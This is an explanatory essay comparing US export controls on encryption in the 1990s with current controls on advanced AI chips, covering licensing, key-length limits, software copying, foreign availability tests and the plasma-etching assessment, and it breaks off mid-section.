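# Hardware chokepoints for AI compute and software-only encryption controls

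## What does an export control do, and what are encryption and AI compute?

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain countries, users or uses. Many governments have such rules, and the United States has applied them to both encryption and advanced AI chips. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The US government long treated encryption products as munitions, but its controls lost much of their effect in the 1990s, after cryptography had become software that anyone could copy. Advanced AI chips are used to train and run artificial intelligence models. In October 2022 the US government announced broad restrictions on selling them to China, and it has revised those restrictions several times since, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

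The chip controls are based on the assumption that chips, the machines that make them and the data centers that house them are physical, come from few firms and are expensive to replicate. It is not yet clear whether these properties are enough to prevent what happened to the encryption controls from happening to the chip controls.

### Lists and licences

The State and Commerce departments do most of the US licensing work. The State Department licenses weapons and other military items, which it keeps on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The authority comes from several statutes. *The U.S. Export Control System* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), an overview for Congress, lists the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control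 Reform Act of 2018 among them.

Which department is in charge matters a good deal to an exporter. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study by an expert committee, compared the State and Commerce Departments in the years when encryption was moving from one list to the other. State could refuse a licence on grounds as broad as the national interest, had no deadline, and faced no review in court. Commerce had 120 days to decide and needed a specific reason to refuse, such as a high likelihood of diversion (the movement of a lawfully sold item to a buyer or country not allowed to receive it). Exporters could challenge its decisions in court. The law also required Commerce, but not State, to consider foreign availability, which roughly means whether buyers could get a comparable product from a source outside the control's reach.

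Introductory guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) gives four questions for working out whether an export needs a BIS licence: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. To classify the item, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; a D instead of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology (know-how). Goods that BIS regulates but does not list get the label EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a licence. The exporter then checks the code against a chart of countries. According to BIS, relatively few dual-use exports need a licence.

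Entries on the Commerce list usually define controlled items by performance figures, which makes the entries precise but easy to design around. In 2023 the government tightened the chip rules partly because Nvidia, the largest US seller of AI chips, and other designers could sell products that fell just under the earlier thresholds.

An export can need a licence because of its recipient or use, even if the item and the country alone would not require one. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect in November 2026, includes limits based on destination, user and use. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia or Singapore now generally need a licence because of the destination. Chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country already needed one because of the user. Chips for a data center in any country that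 will supply a large volume of computing power to Chinese companies need one because of the use, unless the customers only want to run systems that recommend products or posts. (Since an executive order changed the official term, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in such texts instead of "artificial intelligence".) The government can also blacklist a single firm, as it did in November 2026 with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over possible diversion of chips to China.

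When an export requires a licence, BIS can approve it, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. For some items it decides case by case, which is how Nvidia has been selling its H200 chip, a strong model though not its best, to Chinese customers. Conditions typically bind the buyer not to resell the item or put it to another use. For buyers who break the conditions of munitions licences, the National Research Council's committee listed criminal and civil cases in US courts, a cut-off from all further US exports, diplomatic pressure on the buyer's government, and a lawsuit by the seller for breach of contract. The committee said that these remedies can be "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", but that the government does use them. A foreign buyer with no assets in the United States and a government unwilling to extradite has little to fear except losing future supply, which is a serious threat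 only if nobody else sells the item.

### Encryption and key length

An encryption program uses a key, which is a string of ones and zeros, to turn a message into text that looks random. Someone with the key can reverse the process. A good method stays secure even if an eavesdropper knows how it works, because the eavesdropper still has to try keys until the text makes sense. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, the length that US officials in the mid-1990s generally let exporters ship under the lighter Commerce rules, has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, so the search takes 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as long.

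A machine that tries a billion keys a second can run through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. The same machine would need about two years and three months to try every 56-bit key, and roughly 10<sup>22</sup> years to try every 128-bit key. The person sending the message barely notices the difference, since a longer key takes only a few more bytes and perhaps slightly more arithmetic. Because longer keys added so much work for an attacker and so little for the user, strong encryption was valuable to its users and troublesome to intelligence agencies. Anyone who got a copy of a strong program also had its full benefit at once, on a computer they already owned.

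The doubling rule holds for ciphers in which both sides share one secret key. Public-key systems, which two computers can use to agree on that shared key, need much longer keys because attackers have faster methods than trying every possible value. This is why the US limits of the time could set a 40-bit ceiling for shared secret keys and a 512-bit ceiling for public-key systems.

### Chips, training, inference and data centers

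An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, consist mostly of such arithmetic. A laptop's general-purpose processor, which works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, is poorly suited to it. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison, and analysts count mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents". An AI chip also has to read numbers from the memory beside it and swap results with neighbouring chips, and if either link is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. People in the field call this computing power, and the chips that supply it, "compute".

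Training is the process that builds a model. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with more or less random values. The chips run data through it (text, for a language model), measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips weeks or months, and the chips need very fast connections to one another because they have to combine their results at every step. The finished model is a file, which for a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

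Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to get answers. A language model writes its answer a word or a fragment of a word at a time, and each one takes another pass through the weights. One answer takes a minute fraction of the computation used in training, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of what the model writes, including any working it does before it replies. Even a single answer from a big model can require many chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 13 of them just to store a terabyte of weights.

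Data centers are the buildings that house the chips, along with the power supply, cooling and networking that keep them running. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pointed out that the company's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, but Reuters noted that smugglers send servers through third countries and middlemen. The users of a data center can be anywhere. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that "remote access" generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity. The customer receives no chip, software or technical know-how. This fits poorly with export controls, which developed around shipments, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations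 altogether.

### Denial, delay and visibility

People who disagree about whether export controls work often have different standards in mind. The most demanding is denial, under which a control succeeds only if the target never gets the item. Under the standard of delay, a control succeeds if the target gets the item later, or in smaller amounts, than it otherwise would have. Under the standard of visibility, it succeeds if the government learns who is buying and how much, whether or not it stops the sale.

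Officials have wanted all of these at various times. The National Research Council's committee read the history of the Commerce statute as aiming to deny dual-use goods to the Communist bloc and other hostile states. The Bureau of Industry and Security has described its 2022 and 2023 chip rules as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture the ones critical for military advantage. That is close to the language of denial, though "restrict" can mean something less. Denial also works differently for encryption software and chips. One leaked copy of an encryption program defeats it completely, because people can make a million more from that copy. A leaked chip adds only one chip to the supply, and a country that wants to train a leading model needs thousands, so a chip control can leak steadily and still keep the target well short of what it wants.

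After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded that one of the two main purposes of the encryption controls was to slow the spread of strong cryptography, a more modest goal than the 1990s debate might suggest. It noted that senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would shrink in the long run regardless. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs likewise described the US chip rules of December 2024 as "aimed at delaying" China's development of advanced AI. Delay is probably the most realistic of the standards and also the hardest to check, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the control. If the target gets a technology late, the control may be the cause, or the target may simply have been behind.

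The other purpose the committee identified was visibility. Any US firm that wanted to export an encryption product for confidentiality had to bring it to the government first, so officials learned in detail what the product could do and gained some influence over what reached the market. The chip rules work in a similar way. According to Reuters, licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Those approvals did not deny the companies chips, but the government has a record of the applications, which it would not have for smuggled chips. An approval does not prove that the chips arrived or that the buyer kept them. The November 2026 rule is a clearer example of visibility, because it lets US-headquartered companies take advanced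 chips to the five countries with new licence requirements without a licence, provided that they report.

These aims can conflict. If the government refuses every application, honest sellers stop applying and determined buyers turn to channels that leave no paperwork, so the government may see less of the trade. If it approves most applications, it sees a great deal but delays very little. Whether AI chip controls will end up like the encryption controls therefore depends on which aim they are judged by, and showing that they fail at one doesn't necessarily show that they fail at the others.

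Encryption controls became ineffective when the controlled item could be copied. A chip can't be emailed, but it is only one part of an AI system. Methods for training models more cheaply spread through papers and through engineers who know them. A trained model is a file that its developer may publish for anyone to download, although running a large model still requires the hardware. The US government briefly put the files themselves on its control list. A January 2025 rule created entry 4E091 (the E marks it as technology) for the weights of advanced models. The government never enforced that rule, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS removed the entry in November 2026.

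## How did the move from hardware to software end effective encryption controls?

In the decades after the Second World War, an encryption product was usually a machine. A few companies made them, and their best customers were governments, particularly those that did not make their own. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the market of that period as almost entirely military. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and wanted looser controls, so their account gives one side of the dispute.

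The State Department kept all cryptography on the Munitions List, whatever its purpose, and each export needed its own licence naming the product and the customer. This was reasonable for machines, because the maker knew who was buying, and a customer who wanted ten more had to come back for them, which gave the government another chance to refuse. The United States also accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy just after the war, and it coordinated its controls with its main allies through a committee called COCOM. Knowledge of cryptography was also scarce. Until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), cryptography was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and the most advanced methods were secret.

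### Public ciphers and ordinary computers

The US government did much to end that secrecy itself. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed a cipher for protecting unclassified government data and also recommended it to businesses. IBM had designed the original with a 128-bit key, but the version the Bureau adopted used only 56 bits. The NSA had suggested changes to the design, and critics suspected that the agency had weakened it or put a backdoor in it. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely, and some of them seem to have strengthened the cipher against an attack that was not widely known at the time. The Bureau issued the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The standard described every step of the cipher, so a competent programmer anywhere could write a working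 version.

The other big development of the decade, public-key cryptography, came from universities. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private, so two strangers can communicate securely over an open line, which internet commerce depends on.

The NSA tried to slow academic research on cryptography. One of its employees unofficially warned a professional society of engineers that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key methods might break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency also hoped that a study group of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing such research, but the group proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. This began in 1980, and by 1996 the NSA had asked for only a few changes. Diffie and Landau think that the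 government, unable to stop people from publishing ciphers, then used export licences to discourage companies from building them into products.

Ordinary computers made it harder to separate military from civilian encryption, because a cipher is a series of arithmetic steps that any general-purpose computer can carry out. Officials could easily classify a device built to battlefield specifications as military, but an office computer running a cipher works much the same for a general as for a banker. The government tried to sort ciphers by strength, but a bank protecting a billion-dollar transfer needs a cipher as strong as the one an army uses for top-secret messages.

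### Why one copy was enough

In its 1996 study, the National Research Council wrote that governments can control encryption hardware on roughly the same basis as traditional munitions, and gave several reasons why software is harder to control. A floppy disk with an encryption program on it looks exactly like any other floppy disk. People can send the program over telephone lines and the internet with little regard for borders. The underlying methods are pure knowledge, which people can carry abroad in their heads or put in a letter. And once a single copy of the program is abroad, anyone who has it can cheaply make an unlimited number of copies without loss of quality.

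Suppose inspectors catch 99 of every 100 attempts to take a controlled item out of the country. This would work very well against cipher machines, because a buyer who tried to smuggle out 100 would end up with about one. But a buyer who wants a program needs only one success, because the program can be copied. The chance that inspectors catch all of 100 independent attempts is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one copy gets out. With 500 attempts, the chance that at least one gets out is over 99 percent. If everyone who has the program then gives it to one new person each week, there will be more than a million copies after 20 weeks. The actual number of potential attempts was very large, since the Council thought that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet.

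Copying also made the threat to cut off future supply ineffective, since someone with a working copy of a program can keep using it without further supply. The Council added that the hostile states whose messages the United States most wanted to read were also the most likely to pirate American software.

The government twice tried to steer users back towards hardware. In the mid-1980s the NSA said it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would promote hardware modules with secret designs that were incompatible with DES. Banks and other industries that had built their systems around DES worried about the cost of switching. Partly because of this dispute, Congress passed a law in 1987 that made the Bureau of Standards responsible for civilian standards. The bureau was soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it recertified DES the next year. Then in 1993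 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with a secret 80-bit cipher. Federal agencies would each hold part of a copy of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan. The institute still adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few people bought the products.

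### The 40-bit compromise

By the early 1990s US companies were selling millions of copies of word processors, databases and network software, and some customers wanted encryption built in. Since 1990 the government had moved some mass-market products to the Commerce Department's lighter rules case by case, and in 1992 it agreed to a general formula. Accounts differ on who the parties were. The National Research Council, using an NSA chronology, lists an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, which owned the two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4. Both accounts say that products using these ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits got much easier approval.

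The formula came with conditions meant to stop users from turning a weak product into a strong one. The software could not let a user or another program alter the encryption or the way it handled keys. To check the cipher, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared the company's result with the right answer. Officials even claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but let users plug it in. The Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and guessed that it came from political bargaining.

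Outsiders soon showed that 40-bit encryption was weak. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered a message encrypted with the exportable version of Netscape's web software by trying keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with a single graphics computer costing $83,000. That machine tried more than 830,000 keys a second, so it could test every 40-bit key in 15 days, but testing every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years. The weakness therefore came more from the legal limit on key length than from the state of cryptography.

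Yet even 40-bit encryption worried the intelligence agencies. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption marks them as interesting, and an agency can record them and break them later. If even a few percent of the world's traffic were encrypted, however weakly, an agency could no longer sort it quickly or store it all. The deal therefore left companies with a product that customers could see was weak, and the NSA still had reason to fear that it might become popular.

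### PGP and the printed page

Large companies mostly kept to the formula to protect their foreign sales. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, instead wrote an email program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which combined several of the best-known methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread over the internet from 1991. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without saying why.

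Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the government's decision to drop the case against Zimmermann. MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the human-readable version of the program, in a typeface that scanners could easily turn back into a computer file. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects books, and the government did not challenge this one. The connection is only an inference from the two events, but it is plausible, because a prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why Zimmermann's file was a munition when a bookshop could sell the same text to anyone.

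The government never really resolved this problem. *Encryption Export Controls*, a January 2001 overview for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, describes how an engineer named Karn asked to export a book of encryption source code and a diskette holding the same code. The State Department allowed the book and refused the diskette. The Commerce Department told Peter Junger, a law professor, that a textbook chapter containing encryption code needed no licence, but that he would need one to export the software programs he wanted to put on his website. Clinton (1996) defended the distinction in an executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, arguing that the controls applied to the "functional capacity" of software and not to any information in it. The argument has some merit, because a computer can run a file at once, while someone has to type or scan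 a printed page first. But one person can do that in a few days, and everyone else can copy the result.

The rules also applied to encryption software that was given away. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explains that the Commerce rules generally exempted software available to the public for free but specifically excluded encryption software from the exemption. This mattered more as open-source development spread. Loose groups of programmers in many countries share and improve open-source code, so there may be no manufacturer to apply for a licence and no single country of origin. If an American group left the encryption out to comply with the rules, foreign programmers could easily add it because they had the rest of the code.

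Companies also had legal ways around the rules. The National Research Council noted that a US firm could sell a product without encryption, including its source code, to a friendly foreign company, which could then add encryption and resell the product from a country with weaker controls. RSA Data Security announced a partnership under which Chinese government scientists would write new encryption software.

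### What the controls still achieved

The controls did not fail as soon as software replaced machines. The National Research Council's committee, which wanted them loosened, found that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography around the world. More than half of all world sales in information technology came from the United States. Most people also use whatever encryption is in their word processor, browser or email software instead of looking for a separate program, and very few foreign companies sold integrated products of that kind with encryption. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no general-purpose software with encryption from any non-US maker. So a few American companies, whose products nearly everyone used, gave the government a chokepoint of a sort.

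Critics pointed to a private survey that had counted 1,181 cryptography products worldwide by March 1996. The committee agreed that foreign suppliers were many and varied, but most of what they offered was separate security software, which people use less because it is less convenient. Large firms were unlikely to rely on free programs from the internet, which came with little support and no reputable company behind them. When the committee read the brochures and manuals of some of the foreign products, it found elementary mistakes, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key. However, the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

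The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law placed no limit on it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second, stronger version for domestic customers would cost money to support, and foreign customers would see that theirs was worse. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in boxes but a weak one for download, because people abroad could reach the download, and most Americans downloaded the weak one. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT with 40-bit encryption worldwide. Domestic users could replace the encryption with something stronger, but the committee expected that many would not. Diffie and Landau argue that by this time the government was using export controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad.

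The controls deserve only limited credit, partly because they had little effect on the most important targets. Major powers generally used ciphers of their own design, and the committee said that some foreign targets were already using encryption that was unbreakable for all practical purposes. The controls worked mainly on businesses, smaller governments and ordinary people, who used the encryption built into the products they bought.

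The other reason is that few people were asking for encryption. The committee noted that Americans, who could buy encryption of any strength, did not use it much either. This is limited evidence of low demand, because the export rules also reduced the encryption in software sold to Americans. The committee concluded that the low use probably came from some combination of the controls and indifference to security, but it did not try to estimate how much each contributed. Nobody has a good way to separate the two, because no comparable country made the same software without controls.

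If the controls had lasted largely because few people wanted strong encryption, they were more vulnerable than they seemed. Once shops and banks started to move onto the internet, many more people had a reason to want strong encryption, and the methods were already public.

### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 the Clinton administration moved encryption, apart from products designed for military use, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), the president's memorandum ordering the transfer, attached conditions that limited the relaxation. It classed encryption source code as a product, not as technical information. It also treated putting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad. An executive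 order issued the same day gave the Justice Department a vote on licences. It also suspended the requirement that Commerce consider foreign availability, a requirement that had been one of the main advantages of being on the Commerce list. Clinton's stated reason for the suspension was that exports could do harm even when comparable products were available elsewhere, and that the evidence for this was classified.

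The administration still hoped to get something like Clipper by agreement. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a feature that would let authorities obtain the key to a message. Products that already had the feature could be exported with keys of any length. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without the promise. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) made the change, and its *Encryption Items* (1998) put it into effect on 31 December. After one technical review, a company could ship 56-bit products almost anywhere except seven countries: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Some buyers in a listed group of countries, such as insurers, hospitals and online merchants, could get products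 with keys of any length.

Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late" because users around the world had by then come to expect 128-bit encryption. Some engineers argued that a cipher stronger than the system around it was pointless, but buyers were unconvinced because a strong cipher seemed to cost no more to build or run than a weak one.

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely stop mattering for encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January 2000, let companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users after a technical review. Widely sold "retail" products could also be exported to government users. A company could generally start selling to non-government customers if the bureau had not objected within 30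 days.

The same rule reflected a large change in officials' views on source code. Someone who published encryption source code without charging licence fees no longer needed a review and only had to email the bureau the web address. The rule also stated that posting code where anyone could download it would not by itself mean that the author knew of a prohibited export. A little over three years earlier, the president had ordered the government to treat such posting as an export.

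Some controls remained. Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and the seven barred countries stayed barred. Products meant to protect large communications networks, the main target of US communications intelligence, did not count as retail. Companies also still had to show most products to the government before exporting them. Officials had said the controls were meant partly to delay the spread of encryption products and partly to learn what those products could do, and the second purpose outlasted the first.

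The last step came from Europe in June 2000, when the European Union's Council of Ministers ended controls on encryption exports within the Union and to a group of close trading partners that included the United States. On 17 July, the US government matched this for the 15 member states and eight other countries, and stopped treating government buyers there separately. The rules implementing this followed in October, according to the Congressional Research Service.

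### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the causes. It created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore and made information harder to contain. They also cite open-source software, because the controls assumed a finished product from an identifiable company that the government could hold responsible. These two causes explain why the controls stopped working, but not why the government gave up in September 1999 rather than a few years earlier or later. The other causes on their list are more useful for explaining the timing.

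Congress was one source of pressure. From 1996 its members introduced bills to take encryption exports largely out of the executive's hands. The 1999 version, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, eventually had 258 cosponsors in addition to its author, Representative Goodlatte, well over half of the House. It had passed all five committees with a say in it and was on its way to the floor when the administration announced the new policy, as Diffie and Landau write, but it was weaker than that suggests. The Congressional Research Service records that the committees reported different versions, two of which would have allowed strict controls. Overriding a veto would also have taken two-thirds of both chambers. Still, the administration had good reason to make the change by regulation, which it could later revise, before Congress made it by law. Gore was also running for president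 and needed support in Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular.

The court record is more mixed than the victory people often describe. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the source code of a cipher he had written. A federal district court in California held that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed, two to one. On 30 September, two weeks after Gore's announcement, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it never became a binding precedent. The rehearing did not take place, and in January 2000 the court sent the case back to the original panel to reconsider in light of the new rules. In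 February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

Other courts had ruled for the government. Karn lost in a district court, which saw the decision to control encryption as a foreign policy matter that it should not second-guess. Junger also lost at first. He won an appeal in April 2000, when a different appeals court held that source code was protected speech, but by then the government had already changed the rules without a court order forcing it to. The Bernstein case probably made waiting riskier, because the Supreme Court might have taken it up and struck down controls on source code altogether. Diffie and Landau say the government was delighted to avoid that.

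European distrust of the United States became a factor late. In December 1998 the administration persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to COCOM, to free mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. That implied controls on anything stronger, though each country could decide for itself. Then a report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies that listened to commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies, and a former director of the CIA acknowledged in March 2000 that this was at least partly true. The US government denied passing secret intelligence to US firms. European controls had until then ranged from none in Denmark to strict ones in France, but governments now had a shared reason to want strong encryption.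 This distrust fits the timing of the June 2000 decontrol much better than that of Gore's announcement, although US officials already knew that Europe might loosen its controls. The January 2000 rule promised that the administration would protect American exporters if it did.

Two further pressures came from inside the government. The military wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would lack strong encryption if export rules discouraged companies from including it. The intelligence agencies had also lost some of their interest in defending the policy. The administration had publicly justified it mostly by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and its proposals had moved towards what police need, which is access to one suspect's messages under a court order. The NSA wanted to search large volumes of foreign traffic secretly, which key recovery would not have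 allowed.

Although they opposed the policy, Diffie and Landau concluded that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the wide deployment of cryptography and that this "succeeded for forty of those years". For some of those decades, hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, so the controls had little to hold back. The claim is more interesting for the period after 1977, when DES was public and computers were spreading, yet the controls still held for well over a decade. Easy copying defeated them only once many people wanted the software and had a network on which to get it. Even then, encryption spread slowly. Writing in 2000, months after the rules had changed, Diffie and Landau described the share of the world's communications protected by cryptography as still "minuscule", partly because of the cost and difficulty of building it into communication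 systems.

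## What is foreign availability, and how has it been tested?

Foreign availability means that buyers can get a comparable product, in sufficient quantity, from a supplier the export control does not cover. If they can, refusing an export licence means the domestic company loses a sale and the buyer gets a comparable product elsewhere. American software companies made this complaint about encryption in the 1990s, and chip equipment makers have made it since.

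The strength of the complaint depends on the rival supplier. Suppose a country wants 100 machines and would normally buy 60 from an American company and 40 from a Japanese one. If the US government blocks the American sales and the Japanese company can quickly build 60 more, the country still gets 100 machines and the American company loses 60 sales. If the Japanese company can build only 30 more, the country gets only 70 machines until a supplier expands a factory. If the Japanese machines break down more often, the country gets all 100 but makes less with them. Foreign availability is therefore a matter of degree, and the US rules have to define how much rival supply makes a control pointless.

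### The legal test

Congress first recommended that licensing officials take foreign availability into account in the Export Administration Act of 1969. The National Research Council describes that law as the first attempt by Congress to balance national security controls against the goal of selling more abroad. The Export Administration Act of 1979 authorized the Commerce Department to investigate whether foreign supply had made a control ineffective. The procedure is in Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, and it has four criteria:

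- The item must be "available-in-fact", meaning that the target country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- The source must be outside US jurisdiction.
- The item must be of comparable quality. It has to meet the specifications on the Commerce Control List and resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and in anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.
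- The quantity must be large enough to make the US control ineffective.

For countries that the rules call "controlled", including China and Russia, a sufficient quantity is one that meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military strength. Commercial demand does not count, and an army needs far fewer chips than makers of phones and cars, so a fairly small local producer could satisfy the quantity criterion while most civilian buyers still went without. The list of controlled countries is out of date. The text in force in June 2026 still includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania, which have all since joined NATO.

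Anyone can submit a claim of foreign availability. A company that has been refused a licence has 90 days to argue that its customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. If the claim succeeds, the government approves only the items and quantities in that application. A claimant can also ask the government at any time to remove the control entirely. The Commerce Secretary has four months to decide on such claims. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government must remove the national security control unless the President decides that doing so would harm national security. In that case, the President must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply.

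The procedure covers only national security controls. If a control also has a foreign policy reason, the government can keep it on that ground. The rules on the most advanced chipmaking tools require a licence both for national security and for "regional stability", which is a foreign policy reason, so a finding of foreign availability would remove only the national security requirement. Part 768 still cites the 1979 Act as its authority, although the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has replaced most of that Act.

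The foreign availability test never bound the government on the encryption products that exporters cared about most. Munitions law left foreign availability to the State Department's discretion. When the products moved to the Commerce list in 1996, President Clinton ordered them exempted from the test, and Part 768 still contains that exemption.

### Counting encryption products

The companies that opposed the controls still had a reason to show that foreign encryption was available, because they wanted to persuade Congress and the administration. The president of Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, presented its survey of foreign products to a House subcommittee in October 1993. *Encryption Policy for the Global Information Infrastructure* (Hoffman, 1995) reports that the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 870 encryption products in 24 countries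 in October 1994. Of these, 476 came from the United States and 394 from other countries, and roughly half of the foreign products used the 56-bit DES cipher.

The totals depended heavily on what each survey counted. More than half of the 870 products were American, and so irrelevant to foreign availability. The 1,181 products that critics of the controls cited in 1996 came from Trusted Information Systems' survey, which was also a worldwide count. The Commerce Department and NSA finding of no foreign products covered only general-purpose software, so it doesn't contradict the surveys.

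The legal definition of comparable quality would not have settled which count to use. A foreign program that encrypts files with DES has the same function, cipher and key length as an American one. But the definition also includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If the purpose was to slow everyday use, a separate program that few people would install was hardly comparable. For a foreign ministry willing to train its clerks, the separate program would have been good enough. The government was worried about both kinds of buyer, so the definition gave no single answer.

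The other dispute was about evidence. The National Research Council's committee reported that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all of the more than 800 products then in its survey, but had obtained copies of fewer than 10 percent of them. The committee pointed out that a brochure does not guarantee that anyone can buy the product. The criticism is fair, but Part 768 lists catalogues, brochures and manuals among the evidence that a claimant may submit.

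Some of the brochures also described weak products. One Danish program used DES with a key of eight typed characters. The committee expected many users to type only letters, all in upper case or all in lower case. There are 26<sup>8</sup> such keys, or about 209 billion, which is about a fifth of the 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. Such a user would have had less protection than the 40-bit encryption the US government allowed American companies to export, even though a survey would record the program as using a 56-bit cipher. An Israeli program allowed the minimum key length to be set at zero and came with a "super-password" from the vendor. A British one recommended a single master key for a whole organisation.

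These flaws don't show that foreign competitors posed no threat to American companies, because the legal test is whether the foreign product is comparable, and American products could be just as bad. The committee cited a magazine reviewer with no skill in cryptography who tried to open "protected" files made by eight popular American programs and succeeded with four of them in less than two hours.

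Everyone doing the counting had a stake in the result. The trade group's members wanted to export, the NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and Trusted Information Systems was promoting its own software for a form of key recovery. Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University, wrote in 1995 that the Commerce Department appeared convinced that strong encryption was available abroad and was studying how badly the controls hurt American firms. He also mentioned an American company that had set up an independent laboratory overseas to develop encryption products it could sell almost anywhere, so export controls had created some of the foreign supply that critics cited against them.

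### Plasma etching, 2014 to 2016

The government did apply the full legal test to a kind of chipmaking machine. To make a chip, a factory prints a pattern on a silicon wafer with light, then cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Plasma etching tools do the cutting with an electrically charged gas. The control covered anisotropic tools, which cut almost straight down. Small features need this because sideways cutting would eat into the neighbouring lines.

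According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), exporters needed a licence to send an etching tool to China if it was designed for features of 65 nanometres or less and its etching varied by no more than 10 percent across the wafer. That variation was measured at three standard deviations, leaving out no more than the outer 2 millimetres of the wafer. Factories use these tools to make flash memory and microprocessors, as well as the transistors and converters in military radars.

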